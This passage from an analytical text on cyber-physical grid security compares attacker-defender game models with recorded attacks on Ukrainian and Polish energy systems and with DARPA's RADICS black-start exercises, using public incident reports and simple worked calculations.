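An equilibrium describes play after both sides have settled on their strategies. Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, argue that this picture is incomplete when both attackers and defenders use software agents built on large language models. Such agents can plan, use tools, remember earlier encounters and change their methods in response to the other side. Li and Zhu therefore describe attack and defence as processes that adapt to each other. Their example is malware detection, where a defender trains a detector, attackers alter their programs to evade it, the defender retrains it, and the attackers adapt again. They regard this cycle as built into defences that learn, not as a fault in any particular detector.

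The chapter still uses equilibrium, as a standard for designing a group of agents so that neither an agent nor an adversary can gain by changing its behaviour alone. One of its case studies, from earlier work on a system called PenHeal, has one agent look for weaknesses in a test system while another chooses repairs within a budget. The earlier study reported more effective repairs and lower overheads than a version without this coordination. The chapter is conceptual and contains no new experiment on whether learning attackers and defenders reach an equilibrium, or how much damage occurs on the way.

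The two-substation game shows why the path matters. Suppose both sides learn by reacting to the previous round. The operator protects the substation the attacker just struck, and the attacker strikes the one the operator just left unprotected. If the operator starts by protecting north and the attacker by striking south, the losses are 4, 0.5, 4 and 0.5 hours, and then the cycle repeats. The average loss is 2.25 hours, compared with 2 at the saddle point, and half the attacks cause twice the saddle-point loss. If the attacker learns faster and always finds the unprotected substation before the operator moves, customers lose 4 hours every time.

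## Whether modelled trajectories match recorded attacks and exercises

Investigators have reconstructed a few attacks on energy systems in enough detail to compare them with the models. The best documented are the attacks on the Ukrainian grid in 2015 and 2016, on a heating network in Lviv in 2024, and on Polish wind farms, solar farms and heat plants in December 2025. In a series of US exercises, teams have tried to restore a small live grid while others attacked it.

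### The Ukrainian grid in 2015 and 2016

The 2015 attackers had access to the power companies' networks more than six months before the blackout, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. They used the time to learn how to operate three different control systems. The study counts at least 27 disconnected substations, but the true figure must be higher because one of the three companies alone reported 30, which were without power for three hours. Outages lasted up to six hours, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek.

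The attackers had also prepared for the response. They damaged the devices that pass commands to the substations, so operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even from an uncompromised computer. At one or more of the companies, they scheduled a cut in backup power to the company's own buildings and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. The companies worked around the damage by sending crews to operate the switches by hand.

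The companies' operations were still constrained on 25 February 2016, 64 days after the attack, when ICS-CERT, a US government team that later became part of CISA, issued its alert. The cyber state was therefore degraded for at least 250 times as long as the longest outage. For a customer who lost power for six hours, the resilience index over those 64 days is 1 − 6/1,536 = 0.996, so the attack barely lowers it.

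A year later, attackers cut off a substation in Kyiv. Slowik (2018), in *Anatomy of an Attack*, finds that they were in the utility's office network by October 2016, and possibly as early as January. They reached the control network on 1 December. In the slides for the same talk, Slowik (2018) dates the blackout to 23:53 on 17 December and notes that the utility switched to manual operation and began restoring power within 30 minutes. CCDCOE's *Industroyer*, an entry in a legal database run by a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, puts the loss at a fifth of Kyiv's power consumption for about an hour.

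The attackers had programmed their software to start wiping computers two hours after its first action. On these timings, power was already back when the wiping was due to begin. The attackers also tried and failed to disable the relays that protect equipment from damage. Dragos, an industrial security company, believes that the blackout was only a first step towards physical destruction. If so, a modeller who inferred the attackers' aims from the one-hour outage would badly underestimate them.

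### Two days without heating in Lviv

On the evening of 22 January 2024, attackers made the controllers of a district heating company in Lviv report false measurements, and more than 600 apartment buildings lost heating in sub-zero temperatures. The company needed almost two days to fix the outage. *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara, 2024) traces the first possible access to 17 April 2023, about nine months earlier. The attackers installed older software on the controllers that lacked the company's monitoring functions, but they did not try to destroy the controllers.

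Ukraine's security service gave a milder account to The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet. It said more than 600 *households* lost heating and hot water and that the company restored services quickly. If each building has 50 flats, the two accounts differ by a factor of 50 in the number of households affected.

Heating also shows why it matters what a trajectory measures. Suppose that a flat is at 20°C when the heating fails, the outside temperature is −5°C, and the building loses heat at a rate that gives

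T = −5 + 25e^(−t/50)

after t hours. The flat is still at 19°C after 2 hours but falls to about 5°C after 44. A curve of heat delivered drops to zero at once and returns to 100% as soon as the heating restarts, when the flat is at its coldest.

### Wind farms and heat plants in Poland

On 29 December 2025, attackers disabled control equipment at at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. Grid operators could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely, but the sites kept generating electricity, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team. A curve of electricity delivered would therefore stay at 100% throughout. The attackers also changed the passwords and network addresses of communication devices, which made the devices harder to restore.

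On the same day, attackers tried to wipe the computers of a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Security software detected and blocked the attempt. Intruders had been in the plant's network as early as March, but CERT Polska could not confirm that the same people were responsible for the activity in late 2025.

A third attack was more successful. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reconstructs events at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people:

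- From 18 December, the attacker scanned a private mobile network that led to the plant, and then spent a week exploring the plant's own network.
- At about 5:30 on 29 December, the attacker returned to the plant's network.
- At about 7:00, the attack stopped a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water.
- At about 7:30, the operators began to recover, without knowing that anyone was in the network.
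- At about 10:10, the attacker left.

The operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity. But the reset erased the controllers' logs, and investigators needed more than three months to work out what had happened. None of the games described so far makes the defender choose between recovering quickly and preserving evidence that could help stop the next attack.

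The table summarises the cases.

| Case | From intrusion to effect | Loss | Service restored after | Normal control restored after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | More than 6 months | About 225,000 customers | Up to 6 hours | More than 2 months |
| Ukraine, 2016 | 7 weeks to 11 months | About a fifth of Kyiv's consumption | About 1 hour | No clear figure |
| Lviv, 2024 | Possibly 9 months | Heating for 600 buildings or 600 households | Almost 2 days, or "quickly" | No separate figure |
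| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | At least 3 weeks at some sites | No electricity, but remote control of 30 or more sites | No interruption | No clear figure |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | At least 11 days | One turbine and a water treatment system | A short outage, not felt by customers | No clear figure |
| Larger Polish heat plant, 2025 | Possibly 9 months of access | None, as the attack was blocked | No interruption | No clear figure |

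### Restoring a live grid on Plum Island

RADICS, a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA, used real electrical equipment to test recovery from a cyber-attack. DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) describes the programme's seven exercises, held between 2017 and 2020. The test grid, on Plum Island off Long Island, consisted of miniature substations joined by power lines. Researchers and volunteers from power companies had to restore electricity to a critical building while a red team, playing the attackers, tried to stop them.

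Each exercise was a black start, which means restarting a grid without outside power. *Talking After Lights Out* (2021), a paper on an emergency communication network built for the programme, explains that operators have to add generation and demand in small steps to keep the two in balance. A small generator supplies one substation, then the next, until there is enough power to start a larger generator. Engineers call this chain of substations a crank path.

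The press watched part of the exercise in November 2018. Sobczak (2018) reports in *Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test* that, in the scenario, much of the US grid had been down for a month and backup batteries were flat. One of the two fictional utilities had orders to keep the critical building powered whatever happened. It assumed its computers were untrustworthy and sent people to work the switches by hand, as the Ukrainian companies had done.

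CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats* reports that by the sixth of the seven days, the teams had synchronised the two utilities' grids but were struggling to keep them stable. The organisers then released a data-wiping attack that forced the teams to rebuild much of the network's configuration. The researchers also mistook some normal grid activity for attacks. Newman (2018) describes another attack during the exercise that tripped the breakers in all seven low-voltage substations and forced the operators to start again from nothing.

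According to T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* (2020), progress was slow because the teams had to check every step. A repaired component could be infected again almost as soon as somebody connected it to one that was still infected.

A simple model shows when such caution is worthwhile. Suppose that a team has to restore seven substations one after another, at 6 hours each, and that attacks arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour. If each attack undoes all the work so far, the average time to finish a job that takes T hours without interruption is

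(e^(λT) − 1)/λ

The team could instead spend 3 more hours securing each substation, so that an attack undoes only the work on the current one. The formula then applies to each 9-hour job separately. These are the average times to restore all seven:

| Attacks | Restore quickly | Secure each substation first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 hours | 63 hours |
| One every 48 hours on average | 67 hours | 69 hours |
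| One every 24 hours on average | 114 hours | 76 hours |

Securing each substation wastes time if the attacker has gone, makes little difference if there is one attack every two days, and saves a day and a half if there is one attack a day. The operators' best choice therefore depends on whether they think the attacker is still active. The operators of the smaller Polish plant did not know whether the attacker was.

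DARPA reports that in the last exercise, a five-day event in October 2020, staff from utilities and the National Guard ran the new tools themselves instead of relying on the researchers. It also concludes that the tools can detect threats on a grid. But it gives no restoration times and no comparison with teams that lacked the tools, so its account does not show how much time the tools saved. The article in T&D World says that one tool gave an accurate picture of the grid in every exercise so far, but it was written by the chief scientist of the organisation that developed that tool.

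The programme also showed that real operators cannot plan a recovery as quickly as those in the staged models. In an attacker-defender model, the operator immediately solves a power-flow problem for whatever is left of the grid. According to DARPA, an operator who loses the control system must use manual procedures, and engineers can spend weeks building models of the grid from incomplete data. *SUGAR-R* (2019), which DARPA partly funded, proposes software to simulate each step of a crank path when the control system is unavailable. DARPA says that a prototype from this research cut the modelling time from days to minutes or seconds on an ordinary laptop. Until operators have such tools, a staged model with the right repair options may still underestimate how long it takes to choose among them.

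### Where the cases agree with the models and where they differ

In the three-state game from the section on stochastic games, repair takes the grid from the degraded state straight to normal. But in Ukraine in 2015, service returned long before the companies regained normal control, and at the smaller Polish plant the operators began to recover while the attacker was still in the network. The game can represent this if repair leads to the compromised state instead. With the other figures unchanged, the future loss from the degraded state then rises from 53.5 to 71.3 hours, because the intruder can cut customers off again without having to break in. Treating restored service as a full recovery therefore underestimates the loss by a quarter in this example.

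All or much of the recovery was manual in both Ukrainian blackouts and at the start of the 2018 exercise. The model by Liu and colleagues is realistic in this respect, since crews take over where remote switching fails. Its timing is less realistic, because service returns to normal after 61 minutes, whereas one Ukrainian company's substations were without power for three hours.

Recovery time depends partly on staffing, which an operator can change. If each of 30 substations takes one crew an hour, including travel, ten crews need three hours and five crews need six. An intruder cannot disable these crews remotely, so they help protect the system as well as repair it. The advantage is smaller at unstaffed sites such as the Polish wind farms, because somebody has to travel there first.

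The attackers acted against restoration in 2015 and 2016 and again in Poland. In Lviv, the loss of monitoring may have slowed the recovery, but Graham and colleagues do not say whether the attackers intended this. Most of the staged models leave out attacks on restoration, because the attacker acts once and then waits for the operator to respond. This omission matters more for the control system than for the power supply. In 2015, manual switching restored power within hours despite the sabotage, but the companies had not returned to normal operation two months later. A model that counts only undelivered electricity would assign this sabotage almost no value and so wrongly predict that attackers would not attempt it.

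The durations also varied widely, from 11 days to nine months or more between intrusion and effect, and from about an hour to almost two days to restore service. A constant transition rate allows for some of this variation because it produces random waiting times, but it cannot explain coordinated strikes. The 2015 attackers struck three companies within half an hour, and the Polish attackers struck 30 or more sites in one day. The chance of this would be practically zero if each site had its own independent rate. Games in which the attacker chooses when to strike, like the one by Hasan and colleagues, are closer to these events. The attacks in Lviv and Poland also came during freezing weather, when a loss of heating would do most harm, although nobody has shown that the attackers chose the dates for that reason.

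The evidence on whether attackers maximise damage is mixed. In 2015, attackers adapted their methods to each company's equipment, as a well-informed player would. In Poland, the attack on the wind and solar farms was partly automated, and it damaged devices in the order of their network addresses instead of starting with the most important. CERT Polska notes that the attackers had enough access to risk interrupting generation, but no interruption occurred. They may have wanted something other than a loss of electricity, or misjudged what their actions would do. At the smaller plant, the scan of one part of the network began with the main control system, which suggests the attacker already knew where it was. Worst-case models are compatible with all of this because they only set an upper limit on the damage, so a small loss is not evidence that the predicted worst case is accurate.

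### What the records cannot settle

Successful attacks on physical systems are rare, and those that become public are not a random sample. The smaller Polish plant was undergoing maintenance, and its owner first blamed the shutdown on a contractor's mistake. CERT Polska investigated only because it knew of the other attacks that day. Otherwise, the shutdown might have been recorded as an engineering fault. Failed intrusions are even less likely to appear in public records, so these cases cannot provide the success rates that the games need.

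Four campaigns are also too few to support strong conclusions. The attackers clearly acted against restoration in three of them. Even if the four were independent and typical, the true share of such attacks in which attackers do this could be as low as 25% at the 95% confidence level. They are probably not independent, since Slowik reports strong links between the groups behind the two Ukrainian blackouts. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska blamed the Polish attack on a group linked to Russia's security service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed it, with moderate confidence, to a different group. To estimate one attacker's habits from several incidents, a modeller has to know which incidents that attacker carried out.

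Much of the evidence is missing too. Attackers wiped logs in Ukraine and Poland, and the US government's account of the 2015 attack is based on interviews. SANS and E-ISAC had access to malware samples and some logs, but no recordings of network traffic during the attack were available. The missing data are often what a game would need, such as when a defender could first have noticed the intruder and which of the intruder's attempts failed.

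Better records would still not show what the attackers would have done against a different defence. In the two-substation game, the attacker's saddle-point strategy is to choose the target by tossing a coin. A single attack on the south substation would favour the explanation that the attacker always strikes south by only 2 to 1, because an attacker who tosses a coin would strike there half the time. Five attacks in a row on the south would favour it by 32 to 1, but no operator would leave its defences unchanged for that long, and each change would create a new game.

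None of the results in the earlier sections comes from a game fitted to one of these incidents. Exercises are a more promising source of data, because the organisers can record both sides' choices and run the same attack against different defences. In RADICS, however, the attacks became more damaging with each exercise, the test grid grew, and the researchers kept changing their tools. In 2018, the organisers also adjusted the difficulty during the exercise to find the limits of the tools, so the red team's success rate is weak evidence of how often real attackers would succeed. A controlled comparison on live equipment would be slow. For example, 30 five-day runs with each of two defences would take 300 days, whereas the truck researchers could repeat an attack in simulation as often as they needed.
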